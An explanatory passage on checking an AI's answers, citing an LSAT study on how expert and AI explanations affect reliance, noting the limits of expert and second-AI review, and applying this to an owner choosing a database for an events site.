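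The evidence on experts' explanations is mixed. In the LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they helped students somewhat, but less than the AI's own did. Students who read the experts' explanations corrected 36.2% of the AI's mistakes and accepted 68.3% of its correct answers, compared with 89.2% of correct answers for students who read the AI's explanations. So an expert's explanation isn't necessarily the most useful, even to people who can follow it. Still, every group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

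An owner who asks an expert to make the judgement doesn't have to detect the mistake. But the tutors' training didn't make them more accurate overall. They rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than lay people did, but also more of its right ones. A second AI is cheaper than a developer, but Gao and Xiao's agents often changed their methods after reviewing one another's work, apparently by imitation.

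For the events site, it would probably be worth paying a developer to spend half an hour reviewing the choice of database and library, since moving to another database later could take days. The developer would recognise an unsuitable library much faster than the owner could learn to. But the developer may well approve the nightly update unless the owner mentions that organisers often cancel on the day of the event.
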